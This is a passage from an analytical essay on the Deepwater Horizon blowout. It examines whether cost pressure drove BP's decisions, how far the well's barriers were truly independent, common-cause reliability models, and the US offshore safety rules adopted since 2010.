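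The more dangerous change was to the order of the work. On 14 April the plan was still to set the second plug while the mud was in place. The next day Morel emailed the engineers on shore from the rig, saying that people there recommended putting in seawater before setting the plug. "Does anyone have issues with this?" he asked. Hafle replied that it seemed fine to him. From then on, the plan was for the crew to replace the mud in the riser with seawater while the primary cement was the only physical barrier.

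BP later said it preferred to set the plug in seawater because mud can contaminate cement. The Commission accepted that other operators do this, but found no evidence that any had done it so deep without another barrier. BP could have set the plug in mud, used a mechanical plug, or put heavier mud in the well below the plug. The Commission could not tell whether BP's order of work saved any time, so the change that did most to remove the well's barriers is weak evidence that BP was rushing.

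### Changes without a review

BP took more care over its designs before drilling, which could not start until engineers from outside the team had reviewed the plan for the well. After that, the main check was management of change, a formal review of the risks of changing a design or procedure, done before the change is made. From the Deepwater Horizon's arrival until the blowout, the Macondo team used this process three times: for a change in the size of a casing string, for the decision to stop drilling early, and for the long string. Nobody used it for the abandonment plan, the centralizers or the cement recipe.

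The chief counsel attributed this mostly to a gap in BP's rules, which required a review when the team departed from the approved well plan but not when it changed a drilling procedure. BOEMRE instead concluded that the team had not followed the rules, because BP's drilling policy required a review of any significant change to a drilling plan and the company's "golden rules" of safety extended this to procedures. Gregg Walz, who led the drilling engineers, told BP's investigators that the process was not clear to the Macondo team.

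The team had also kept a risk register, a spreadsheet for listing what might go wrong and who should deal with it. The team filed all 23 risks under cost, schedule or production. It left the health and safety category empty and classed a loss of well control as a cost. BOEMRE found no risk analysis in the register from after 20 June 2009, more than three months before drilling began.

A shortage of time does not fully explain why BP mishandled matters it had known about for weeks. Ronnie Sepulvado told Guide in February that he would be away for training in late April. Guide approved Bob Kaluza as his replacement on 12 April without looking at Kaluza's performance evaluations, and nobody carried out the review that BP required for a change of personnel. Sepulvado's handover was a short email. BOEMRE thought there had been enough time to find someone more suitable. The chief counsel saw no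 reason why BP could not have settled the abandonment plan much earlier.

### The reorganisation

In early April BP reorganised the division responsible for Macondo. Until then, the engineers and operations staff on a well had reported to one manager. Guide, who ran operations, and David Sims, who ran the engineering team, had been equals. BP separated the two groups and promoted Sims over Guide. Walz took Sims's old job but reported to a different manager. The lowest-ranking person with authority over both engineering and operations was now Pat O'Bryan, the vice president for drilling in the Gulf. BOEMRE counted nine people responsible for Macondo who had been in their jobs for less than six months.

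Guide and Sims were already on bad terms. In March, after the second kick, Sims wrote to Guide, "We cannot fight about every decision." Sims also complained in an unsent email that Guide argued with every opinion and avoided making decisions so that he could criticise them later. The March kick had gone unnoticed for at least 30 minutes. BP's policy called for a formal investigation, but Guide only talked to the men involved, who admitted they had "screwed up".

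On 17 April Guide wrote to Sims that four days of last-minute changes had brought the well site leaders to their wits' end, and that they had told him they were "flying by the seat of our pants". Guide asked what authority he now had and warned that the operation would not succeed if this continued. Sims replied that he was about to leave for dance practice and would talk that afternoon. He thought some late changes were unavoidable in a well this difficult, and that with more time to plan the casing job the team would have sorted everything out before the job reached the rig. Sims later said he had taken the email as passing frustration, and Guide's other emails that day support this.

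The chief counsel saw no reason BP could not have paused the work until the planning caught up. A pause would have cost more than half a million dollars a day in rig hire, so it is hard to separate the effects of confusion and cost on the decision to continue. Sims did not mention stopping in his reply, and it is unclear whether he rejected the idea because of the cost or never thought of it.

### What the companies rewarded

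BP urged its engineers to approach the "technical limit", the time a well would take if everything worked perfectly. The rig's crew compared its time on each task with the fastest on record. Senior drilling staff could earn annual bonuses of more than $100,000 on top of salaries of more than $200,000, and the bonuses depended partly on performance reviews. Early in 2010 Sims said that his and Guide's top priority was to deliver wells at or below their target times. Guide's 2009 review praised him for championing an "every dollar counts" culture, though his supervisor also told him to bring safety up to the level of his drilling performance.

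BOEMRE examined 13 reviews of BP staff and found that 12 measured cost savings, but it found no comparable measure for occupational safety. That finding overstates the gap, because the chief counsel found that Guide's targets put safety first, measured by the number of recordable injuries. However, the targets included no measure of process safety, the prevention of disasters such as fires, explosions and blowouts. A team could have an excellent injury record and still run a high risk of a blowout. BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig on 20 April partly to recognise its performance.

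The U.S. Chemical Safety Board similarly found that BP's corporate policies focused on production, personal safety and lagging indicators, which measure harm after it has happened, and that individual performance plans had no measures of process safety. Transocean had recognised that it needed such measures, but its bonuses still gave too little weight to preventing major accidents. According to BOEMRE, 60 percent of a rig worker's bonus depended on cost-related items and 20 percent on safety.

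After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, BP developed a stronger system for managing risk, but the Chemical Safety Board found that BP introduced it too slowly for Macondo to benefit. BP also failed to carry through a 2008 initiative to divide responsibility for risks and barriers between itself and its drilling contractors. The agency also criticized how directors and shareholders oversaw BP and Transocean. It wanted better public reporting on process safety, which American financial regulation did not require.

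Money may have affected maintenance as well. The contract required BP to pay for at most 24 hours of certain repairs a month. Some of the crew worried that drilling took priority over maintenance. The rig had not gone into dry dock in nine years, which Guide suggested was because Transocean insisted on its daily rate during repairs. A Transocean manager testified that the company would have made any necessary repair whatever the cost. The chief counsel could not tell who was right. Apart from the blowout preventer, he found no reason to think that poor maintenance had contributed to the accident.

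These findings establish what BP and Transocean encouraged. They do not show that anyone skipped a test to earn a bonus.

### Did anyone knowingly trade safety for money?

The Commission could not say whether anyone at the companies had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, had told a public hearing in November 2010 that his team had found no such case. The team had also prepared a chart of time-saving decisions, but the Commission withheld it from the hearing. In his report the following February, however, Bartlit thought it reasonable to infer that the overruns had influenced decisions, "conscious or unconscious". BOEMRE found no explicit statement of a trade-off either, but it named BP's cost- and time-saving decisions as a contributing cause of the blowout because BP had made them without planning for what might go wrong.

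Congressional investigators were harsher. In June 2010 Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak, who led a House committee's inquiry, wrote to BP's chief executive that the company appeared to have repeatedly accepted a greater risk of a blowout to save time or money. They cited five decisions, including those on the long string, the centralizers and the cement log. They wrote the letter eight weeks after the accident, before any of the main inquiries had reported.

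The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found in 2014 that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and willful misconduct, and it later refused BP's request to amend the findings or hold a new trial. Judge Carl Barbier described BP's decisions in drilling the well as driven by profit. He concluded that BP knew the well carried a high risk of a blowout, as AFP (2014) reported, and that its decisions were "an extreme departure from the care required under the circumstances". According to the law firm Burr & Forman, he focused on the dangerous decisions made shortly before the explosion.

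Barbier found Transocean and Halliburton negligent, but not grossly so. His division of fault reflects that distinction, with about two-thirds assigned to BP. Another law firm's summary, Montgomery McCracken's *BP Found Grossly Negligent for Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2014), notes that he held BP liable under both the Clean Water Act and general maritime law.

The ruling is stronger evidence that BP took unjustifiable risks than that it took them to save money. Barbier defined gross negligence by how far conduct falls below proper care, whatever the reason. A team that ignored a danger out of overconfidence could be just as grossly negligent as one that ignored it to save a day's rig hire.

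### Other explanations

The engineers' fear of cracking the rock again is enough to explain much of the cement job, even if cost played no part. But it does not explain why BP removed the mud before setting another plug, or why nobody waited for the foam tests.

Poor communication explains what happened on the rig better than it explains the decisions made on shore. The men running the negative pressure test on the rig had heard too little about the doubtful cement. But BP's engineers on shore already knew about the lost mud, the missing centralizers and the trouble with the float collar when they sent the logging crew home.

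Confusion over authority could explain why the plans kept changing, and perhaps why Guide reversed Walz's order for more centralizers. But it does not explain why the changes favoured speed. A confused team should sometimes waste time by running an unnecessary test or waiting for equipment it does not need.

The apparent preference for speed may come partly from how investigators chose their examples. The Commission was looking for risky decisions that might have saved time, so unsurprisingly most of those it listed did. BP also made choices that cost time or money, which neither list includes. It stopped drilling early, and told its partners that this was for "well integrity and safety". In September 2009 it would not let the rig resume work until Transocean had made certain repairs. It also paid to have extra centralizers and a logging crew flown out, though it used neither.

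Hindsight can also make the slower option look safer than it was. Guide argued that waiting for better centralizers was risky too, because it would have left the hole open for longer. The chief counsel accepted that waiting carried some risk, but found that nobody had systematically compared it with the risk of going ahead.

"Cost pressure" can mean that the overrun at Macondo pushed this team into risks it would otherwise have avoided. There is little evidence for that. One well site leader said the cost was a concern, but he and nearly everyone else said they felt no more need to hurry than usual. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the small savings and BP's earlier plans to extend the work also suggest that the team was under no unusual pressure.

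There is a better case that BP normally favoured the faster option, whether or not a well was running late. The company had calculated the savings from the lockdown sleeve before most of the overruns. Guide rejected the extra centralizers partly because they would take ten hours of rig time. On 20 April a contractor, Ross Skidmore, suggested an extra cleaning run to make it easier to fit the sleeve. Guide replied that nobody would ever know whether his "million dollar flush run" had been needed, and asked how it would help BP lead the industry. In a company with this attitude, a second barrier or an extra test could easily look like waste. The chief counsel suggested that the cement log may have seemed unnecessary because the crew was about to run a pressure test anyway.

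Both lists cover only Macondo, so they cannot show whether BP's team behaved differently when it was late. To find out, researchers would need to compare Macondo with wells that the same people drilled on time and without an accident. Kodiak, which BP finished under budget in 2008, is one candidate. Engineers who did not know how each well had turned out could list its main decisions and judge whether each had a slower, safer alternative. If the team had skipped as many checks at Kodiak as at Macondo, the overrun would be a poor explanation, though a general preference for speed might still explain the decisions. Testing that would require comparing BP with other oil companies. Even a long record of wells without accidents would not show that the shortcuts were safe, because a blowout usually takes several failures at once, and a team can make the same bad decision for years before the other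 failures occur alongside it.

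## Were the barriers ever independent?

How often several barriers fail together depends on more than how often each one fails. Two barriers are independent if the failure of one gives no information about whether the other will fail. Only then can engineers multiply the separate chances:

chance that A and B both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails

If barriers A and B are not independent, the chance that both fail is the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B fails when A has already failed. Suppose that each fails once in 100 times. If they are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 times. If B fails half the time when A has failed, they fail together once in 200 times, which is fifty times as often. Testing B alone would not reveal the difference, because B would still fail once in 100 times.

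Defence in depth gets most of its strength from this multiplication. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP warned in its operating manual that "even the best barrier will not achieve perfect reliability". Companies use several barriers for that reason. The protection added by the extra barriers depends on how independent they are.

### Three tests for a protection layer

In a layers of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often a dangerous event begins, then lower that figure for each barrier that should stop it. A barrier counts only if it is an independent protection layer. Under the Chemical Safety Board's three tests, it must be independent of the starting event and of the other barriers, prevent the harm when it works as designed, and allow its performance to be audited. Training and written procedures often fail the first test because poor training can start the event.

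The danger at Macondo began when the crew removed the mud and left the well underbalanced. From that point, the four main barriers compare as follows.

| Barrier | Independent? | Effective if it works as designed? | Can someone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary cement | Mostly, though the same engineers designed it and decided when to remove the mud | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Negative pressure test | No, because the men read it in the belief that the cement was sound | Only if someone acts on a failed result | Poorly, with no written standard for a pass |
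| The crew's watch | No, because the crew thought the well had passed its test | Only if the crew then closes the well in time | Poorly, since fluid was bypassing the meters |
| Blowout preventer | No, because the crew had to notice the kick first | Yes, if it closes early and the pipe is centred | Partly, since routine tests missed the emergency circuit |

None of the four barriers meets every criterion for independence. The cement comes closest, and its main weakness was that only the pressure test could show whether the bottom of the well was sealed. The pressure test could not hold back any oil. It was useful only when the cement had failed, so the relevant probability was that of misreading the test in those cases.

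BP had a written method for this kind of analysis, dated June 2008 and approved for use across the company, including drilling. BP acknowledged in its board records that it had not applied the method to contractors' rigs in the Gulf, which included the Deepwater Horizon. The method might have exposed some of these weaknesses, but its results depend on the analysts' assumptions. Analysts who assumed that the crew would be watching the well would have given the blowout preventer full credit.

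They would also have had to decide what counted as a starting event. In 2009 Transocean recorded 71 kicks across its fleet, six of which got past a blowout preventer and released mud and gas onto a rig. Counting only those six gives 0.05 events per rig, and counting every kick gives 0.6. The Chemical Safety Board favoured the larger figure, because any kick can become a blowout.

BP's risk-rating scale had an assumption of independence built into it. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2022), in *Decisões desastrosas*, the Portuguese edition of his 2012 book *Disastrous Decisions*, applied the scale to a blowout like Macondo. The lowest likelihood rating was for accidents that required several independent failures and had no known precedent. Combined with a very high impact, this rating gave a moderate risk. If the failures were not independent, the likelihood rose one step and the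 risk became high, which Hopkins thought almost anyone would find unacceptable.

BP never used the scale this way. Its 2009 assessment of blowouts in the Gulf rated the danger to people as low, on the assumption that the crew would see the well flowing in time to evacuate. The rating therefore depended on the crew monitoring the well, and it allowed a manager as junior as a wells team leader to accept the risk.

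### Does an open blowout preventer count?

According to Hopkins, the drilling industry's usual rule is to keep at least two physical barriers in place at all times. Whether Macondo met this rule after 8 p.m. depends on whether an open blowout preventer counts as a barrier.

The National Commission did not count the blowout preventer, which left the cement as the only physical barrier. The Chemical Safety Board, describing the well after the cement had failed, called the blowout preventer the only physical barrier that could still have contained the oil, if the crew or the emergency systems closed it. The two descriptions are compatible. Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* calls the cement the only barrier to fluid entering the well, which is more exact, because a valve on the seabed can stop oil from leaving the top of the well once it is shut but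 can't keep oil from entering the bottom, two miles further down.

An open blowout preventer is therefore half of a barrier, and the crew's watch is the other half:

chance that the barrier works = chance that the crew notices in time × chance that the blowout preventer then closes and seals

Suppose, for illustration, that the watch and the blowout preventer each work 90 percent of the time. Because either failure is enough to let the oil through, the combined barrier works 81 percent of the time and fails 19 percent of the time. An engineer who counted them as two separate barriers would expect both to fail only 1 percent of the time, and so would underestimate the risk by a factor of 19.

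A Transocean risk assessment in 2000 named slow action by the crew as a major threat to the blowout preventer's reliability. Hopkins saw a paradox in this, because a crew that watches the well closely will shut it in long before anyone needs the emergency functions, so they are needed when the crew has stopped watching and they are least likely to work.

The deadman system did not depend on anyone noticing a kick, but nothing triggered it until after the first explosion, so it could guard only against the spill. According to Bartlit Beck's summary, the chief counsel concluded that even a flawless blowout preventer would not have saved the 11 men, because the oil and gas had already passed it when the crew reacted.

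### How the failures were connected

Barriers can fail together because a single cause acts on all of them, or because what happens to one makes the next more likely to fail. To prevent the first kind of failure, engineers have to remove the common cause or shield at least one barrier from it. They can prevent the second kind by interrupting the sequence at any point.

The fragile rock was a common cause of weakness in more than one barrier. To avoid cracking it, BP accepted a riskier cement job and reduced the flow that should have closed the valves in the float collar. The rock also affected the pressure test, because BP used fluid left over from plugging its cracks as the spacer, which probably clogged the kill line. BP did not have to pump the leftover fluid into the well, though, and nothing similar connects the rock to the crew's monitoring of the well or to the blowout preventer.

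The belief that the well was sealed undermined one barrier after another, a process Hopkins compares to a row of falling dominoes. After BP's engineers declared the cement job a success, the men on the rig expected the pressure test to confirm it. Once they accepted the test, they saw little reason to watch closely for a kick. They reacted late, so the blowout preventer had to close against a fast flow.

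Before the cement job, people who doubted the cement also relied on the barriers that would come after it. Transocean's senior man on the rig was uneasy about the nitrogen foam and remarked that the blowout preventer's cutters were there for such cases. BP's engineers relied on later pressure tests to settle their doubts about the float collar, but nobody told the men running those tests how much depended on them. Those men trusted the cement because the engineers had approved it, even though the engineers had accepted a weaker cement job because a test would follow.

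This is the most persuasive part of Hopkins's argument. The last two dominoes are less certain. That afternoon, before the pressure test had passed, the crew was already pumping mud straight to a supply boat. The mudlogger on duty complained that this made it impossible to monitor the well properly, but nobody acted on the complaint. A Transocean employee later testified that pumping to the boat was something the rig did. Believing that the cement job had succeeded may have encouraged the crew to do it, but the pressure test cannot have caused it, because the pumping started first. At least part of the poor monitoring looks like habit.

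Hopkins also blames the late reaction for the failure of the blind shear ram, but according to the Chemical Safety Board, the crew could have bent the pipe even if it had reacted promptly. But the delay did let gas into the riser, and it probably ruined the upper annular preventer.

Howard Duhon, an engineer who reviewed Hopkins's book for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, agreed that the cement, the cement log, the pressure test and the monitoring of returning mud were not independent. But he thought the engineers who designed the system had every reason to believe they were. That is too generous about the log, which Hopkins does not count as a separate barrier because the engineers planned to run it only if the cement job showed signs of trouble.

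Companies in dangerous industries do not always rely on a single good barrier. Hopkins cites Jan Hayes's study of senior managers at production plants with strong safety practices. When those managers found a barrier missing, they cut back production or added a temporary one, even if the other barriers seemed sound.

The people making the decisions were another common cause. BP's engineers on shore designed the cement job, cancelled the log, chose the spacer and planned to remove the mud before setting another plug. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council committee thought that one different choice, a liner instead of the long string, could have improved the cement, removed the need for the tube that held the float valves open, and made the pressure test easier to read. The committee also found no sign that anyone in authority on shore, at BP or at the regulator,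 had to review the test results before work continued. An outside reviewer might have kept the team's assumptions from affecting every barrier.

According to Bartlit Beck, virtually all the BP decisions that the chief counsel considered risky came in the weeks after the company's reorganisation. The timing is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because a team decides how to cement and abandon a well at the end of the job anyway. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group's *Final Report on the Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) proposed a broader cause, arguing that people had repeatedly chosen the certain benefit of production over protection against an uncertain failure. That preference could weaken any barrier that takes rig time.

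However, the same people did not make all the decisions. Halliburton developed the cement recipe, and Transocean maintained the blowout preventer and employed the drillers. BP's shore team had great influence over the cement and the test, less over monitoring the well, and very little over the wiring of the control pods.

Finally, one barrier can disable another by working as intended. The pipe ram sealed the space around the drill pipe and probably buckled the pipe out of the blind shear ram's reach. The Chemical Safety Board calculated that if the upper annular preventer had sealed, the pressure trapped beneath it would probably have kept the blind shear ram from cutting even a centred 5½-inch pipe. People in the industry told the Board that the usual assumption was that the annular preventer would be open and the ram would have to overcome only the weight of the mud.

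Earlier work may also have worn out the annular preventer. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, the crew had pulled or pushed 48 tool joints through the closed rubber in the month before the blowout, and apparently nobody tested the seal afterwards.

### Faults that arose separately

The wiring faults in the control pods were not part of any of these links. They were already there when the crew lowered the blowout preventer to the well in February 2010, two months before the mud losses of early April. Stronger rock, better cement or a more alert crew would not have changed the wiring. It was largely a coincidence that the blowout preventer was badly wired on the same night, 20 April, that the well was badly sealed.

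The two pods were only partly independent of each other. Transocean maintained both, and the routine ram tests used a circuit that could not reveal the fault in either pod. Both pods also worked through one shuttle valve, which passes on pressure from whichever pod supplies it, and both acted on one blind shear ram. Duplicating the electronics could not protect against a failure of the valve or the ram.

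Failures can even cancel each other out, as the dead battery and the miswired valve in the yellow pod probably did. An inspector who replaced the battery without testing the valve might have made the deadman system worse.

Any two failures can be traced back to a shared cause, such as a company's culture or a weak regulator. A more useful test is whether a single change would have made both less likely. Better maintenance at Transocean could have caught the wiring fault, but it would not have prevented the misreading of the pressure test. A company that demanded proof before trusting any barrier might have caught both, but that is much harder to show from the evidence.

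### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for common causes, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s. They divide a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable all similar components at once. The shared fraction is called beta (β). If each of two components fails with probability *q*, then approximately:

chance that both fail = β × *q* + ((1 − β) × *q*)²

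The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidences. In an invented example, two identical control pods each fail 1 percent of the time, and beta is 10 percent. Shared failures disable both pods 0.1 percent of the time and coincidences about 0.008 percent, for a total of 0.108 percent. That is nearly 11 times the 0.01 percent expected if the pods failed independently. Adding a third identical pod would remove almost all the coincidences, but the total could not drop below 0.1 percent because the shared failures would remain.

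The model suits duplicated equipment, such as pods that the same people build, maintain and test. It fits Macondo's barriers as a group poorly, since no single cause disabled the cement, the well monitoring and the blowout preventer all at once. It also leaves out chains of events whose order matters.

### A worked example

A shared condition can make an accident much more likely without disabling every barrier. In a hypothetical system with three barriers, an accident happens only if all three fail. Each barrier fails 1 percent of the time in normal conditions and 50 percent of the time under schedule pressure, which applies 10 percent of the time. Within either condition, the barriers fail independently. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for Macondo.

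| Condition | Share of the time | One barrier fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Schedule pressure | 10% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Overall | 100% | 5.9% | 1.25% |

Each barrier's overall chance of failure is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. An engineer who knew only this number and assumed the barriers were independent would calculate the chance of all three failing as 0.059 × 0.059 × 0.059, or about 0.02%. The true figure is 1.25%, about 61 times higher. The engineer would expect one accident in nearly 4,900 jobs, but the actual rate is one in 80. Almost all the accidents happen under schedule pressure.

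Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind only halves the risk, to about 0.63 percent, because it too fails half the time under schedule pressure. If the barriers were independent, it would have cut the risk 17-fold. Limiting schedule pressure to 5 percent of the time would reduce the risk as much as adding the fourth barrier. Protecting one of the original three, so that it failed only 1 percent of the time whatever the schedule, would help far more. The chance of all three failing would then drop to 0.025 percent, a 50-fold improvement.

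A crew that finds one barrier has failed should take it as a warning to trust the others less. If one barrier has failed, there is an 85 percent chance that the job is under schedule pressure, and the chance that a second barrier fails rises from 5.9 percent to about 43 percent. The men at Macondo never had this warning because they did not recognise any of the failures as such.

Testing the barriers only on normal jobs would miss the problem. An auditor would measure a 1 percent failure rate for each one and expect all three to fail together once in a million jobs. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council made a related criticism of blind shear ram tests, which reflected near-ideal conditions at the surface rather than the harsher ones on the seabed.

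Schedule pressure in this example stands for any condition that varies from well to well and weakens several barriers at once. If a company is always in a hurry, all its barriers are weaker on every well, but constant hurry alone does not make their failures cluster on particular wells. That matters because the evidence that BP generally preferred speed is better than the evidence of unusual pressure at Macondo. Rock fragility fits the example more easily because it does vary from well to well.

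### Swiss cheese and complex systems

The best-known picture of defence in depth is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each barrier is a slice, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Hopkins points out that if the holes were independent, a serious accident in a well-defended system would be a freak event.

BP's investigators used this picture and found eight failures, from the cement to the emergency functions of the blowout preventer. This makes the accident look almost impossibly unlucky, because eight independent barriers that each failed one time in ten would all fail together only once in 100 million. Critics complained that BP had identified which barriers failed without asking why.

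Reason's fuller model includes causes of the holes. It places the workplace and the organisation beneath the slices, where they can open holes in several slices at once, whether or not anyone on the front line makes a mistake. The simple picture omits these causes and cannot represent a pipe ram that disables a blind shear ram. The Ecologist's *Avoiding catastrophe* notes that many other reports on the blowout used no model and listed causes without formally treating how they affected one another.

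The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about adding barriers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in unforeseeable ways and there is little time to recover. Safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts and hidden interactions. The buckled pipe and the two opposed coils in the yellow pod fit his argument, but the misread pressure test does not, because the disagreement between two gauges on the same body of fluid was plainly visible. Hopkins traces the blowout mainly to how the companies were organised, and rejects the idea that deepwater drilling was simply too complex to be safe.

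Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argued that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, if the designers have not controlled how the components interact. The pipe ram, for example, sealed as intended, so an investigator looking only for broken parts would have passed over it. Her approach also covers the pressure test, where the people controlling the well had a mistaken belief about its condition and interpreted the gauges to fit that belief.

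Hopkins also cites Leveson's argument that designers should prepare for the worst case they can conceive of, not just the worst they consider likely. A designer who did this for the blind shear ram would have assumed a closed annular preventer and the highest pressure the well could produce. Leveson's method is better than Reason's model at finding such interactions, but engineers still need failure rates to estimate how often those interactions will cause an accident.

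### What can one accident prove?

Correlation between barrier failures cannot be measured from a single accident, and the number of barriers that failed at Macondo is no evidence that they failed for a shared reason. *Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators, Phase I and II* (Holand 2017), a study for the regulator BSEE, uses a database that defines a blowout as a flow that continues after all the technical barriers, or the attempts to activate them, have failed. Every blowout would therefore involve the failure of every barrier, even if the barriers were independent and all failed by extraordinarily bad luck.

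The evidence for the links comes from how the failures happened. Investigators know that the leftover plugging fluid went into the spacer and that the men defended a mistaken theory of the pressure test. The pressure readings and the position of the drill pipe support the Chemical Safety Board's account of the buckling. One well shows that barriers can depend on one another in these ways, but not how often they do.

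Accident rates alone do little to show whether the barriers were independent. BOEM's *Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators for Alaska OCS* (2014), a study for the federal offshore leasing agency, gives 3.45 losses of well control per 1,000 wells drilled in the US Gulf and 2.99 in the North Sea. To detect correlation, researchers would also need to know how often each barrier failed while the others held. Those cases rarely become accidents, so they are easy to overlook. Holand partly filled this gap by searching drilling reports for kicks in Gulf wells begun between 2011 and 2015.

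Transocean's figures for 2009 show how such data might help. Six of its 71 kicks, about 8 percent, got past the blowout preventer and onto a rig. The totals alone cannot show a link, but a much higher share among kicks that crews noticed late, or on wells that were behind schedule, would be evidence of one.

Transocean had also commissioned a confidential study of how blowout preventers performed in real emergencies. According to a New York Times report that Hopkins cites, the study found 11 cases in which deepwater crews had lost control of a well and activated the blowout preventer, which regained control in only six. A 45 percent failure rate is alarming for a last line of defence, but with 11 cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 77 percent. The sample also leaves out crews who closed the well before losing control, so the rate measures how the equipment performs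 after other barriers have failed. That is the right rate to use in the formula for joint failure, and routine tests could not have revealed it.

The link between the crew's watch for kicks and the blowout preventer has the best support from outside Macondo. Holand studied losses of well control worldwide from 2000 to 2014 and found that most of those during drilling, well completion and later repair work happened because crews noticed the kick too late, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BSEE Identifies Early Kick Detection to Prevent Loss of Well Control* (2017). The finding does not show why the crews were late, so it cannot confirm that a passed test usually makes a crew less watchful. It does mean that the two should not count as separate barriers on any rig where the blowout preventer is not closed until the crew notices a kick.

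## Did the reforms after 2010 make the barriers more independent?

The Minerals Management Service could have been a more independent check than anything on the rig, because it had no stake in BP's schedule and no reason to trust the cement. But it also leased the seabed and collected the revenue, and it was poorly equipped to question BP's plan for abandoning the well.

On 16 April 2010 BP asked the agency to approve an unusually deep second cement plug. Federal rules normally allowed a plug no deeper than 1,000 feet below the seabed, though the agency could approve an alternative that was at least as safe. According to the National Commission, the agency approved BP's request in less than 90 minutes. The Commission also found that the agency, like BP, had focused on the original well design and paid far less attention to later changes in procedure. The outside review therefore had the same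 main weakness as BP's own. No rule required a negative pressure test, and the agency had no standard for judging one.

### What the reforms were meant to separate

The Interior Department began breaking up the agency in May 2010. Revenue collection went to a separate office, and by October 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) handled safety. The aim was to keep officials who wanted more drilling from deciding how safe it had to be. The department ordered the split eight months before the Commission reported, although *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, by the environmental group NRDC, credits it to the Commission's recommendation. The Commission wanted a stronger separation, with a safety agency whose head served a fixed term.

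Rules issued in October 2010 and revised in 2012 made the negative pressure test compulsory on deepwater wells like Macondo. Operators must send the regulator their test procedure and pass criteria in advance, and must investigate any flow or build-up of pressure. Under these rules, the Macondo crew would have had to compare the 1,400 psi reading with a written standard instead of making up an explanation on the spot. But the people reading the gauges may still have heard beforehand that the cement job went well.

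The same rules require two independent barriers, one of them mechanical, in each path oil or gas could take up the outside of the casing. The final casing string needs a mechanical barrier as well as cement, and operators may not alter these barriers before or during completion or abandonment. Float valves alone do not count as the mechanical barrier, so a float collar like Macondo's would not be enough. Of all the reforms, this one comes closest to making two barriers physically independent, because bad cement does not weaken a metal plug. The same engineers may still choose both barriers, though, and the same crew may install them.

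Blowout preventers on the seabed now need two shear rams, at least one of which must be able to seal the well. The Deepwater Horizon already had this arrangement, so requiring two rams would have changed little by itself. More usefully, BSEE's 2016 rule required the deadman to close two shear rams in sequence instead of just one. Two rams can still fail together if they share control pods or if the pipe has bent out of reach of both. An appendix by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board covers situations in which a second blind shear ram would not be the best choice.

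Outside engineers must also certify that the rams can work as required. This should catch a mismatch like the one between the Deepwater Horizon's ram and its heavier drill pipe, but the operator hires the certifier. In 2016 BSEE planned to approve the certifying organisations itself, but in 2019 it dropped that plan and left the choice to operators. A certifier will also miss the same faults as the driller and the regulator if all three rely on the same industry guidance, such as the guidance on testing blowout preventers that the Chemical Safety Board criticised.

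Finally, each operator must run a safety and environmental management system, which includes hazard analysis, management of change and regular audits. A 2013 revision brought in outside auditors and gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work. The management-of-change requirement addresses problems like BP's unreviewed revisions to its abandonment plan. The authority to stop work adds less, since Transocean's crew already had it on 20 April and saw no reason to use it. The Chemical Safety Board objected that the required hazard analysis did not focus on reducing the risk of major accidents, so a company could satisfy the rule by analyzing lesser hazards.

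### The well control rules since 2016

BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016) consolidated the regulator's well-control requirements and added new ones. BSEE has revised them twice since and proposed another revision in February 2026.

| Rule | Main changes | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two shear rams, real-time monitoring, safe drilling margins, centralizers, outside reviews of equipment | Recommendations from the Macondo investigations |
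| 2019 | Looser requirements in parts of well design, cementing, monitoring and containment | Unnecessary burdens on operators |
| 2023 | Faster analysis of equipment failures, more reporting to the regulator | Incident data and experience since 2016 |
| 2026 (proposed) | Slower analysis of failures, less reporting to the regulator | Undue burden and duplicate paperwork |

The drilling margins, which keep the mud pressure at least a set amount below the fracture limit, matter most for rock as fragile as Macondo's. Shale Experts' *U.S. BSEE Releases New Offshore Drilling Regulations* lists them among the main features of the new rules. Keeping to a margin can force an operator to stop drilling before the rock becomes so difficult to cement that several barriers weaken at once.

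The 2019 rule, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019), left most of the 2016 text unchanged. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, supported it. Erik Milito, one of its vice presidents, said the rule would help manage risks and better protect workers, according to Offshore Engineer's *BSEE Revises Well Control Rule*. Environmental groups sued the following month. Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a law school's regulatory tracker, records their allegation that BSEE had disregarded the expert findings behind the original rule without a reasoned explanation. It also cites reports that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule before revising it. So many waivers could mean that the rule was impractical or that the regulator was lenient, and the total alone doesn't show which. In either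 case, how strictly a rule applies depends on the officials who grant exceptions, as BP's cement plug had shown.

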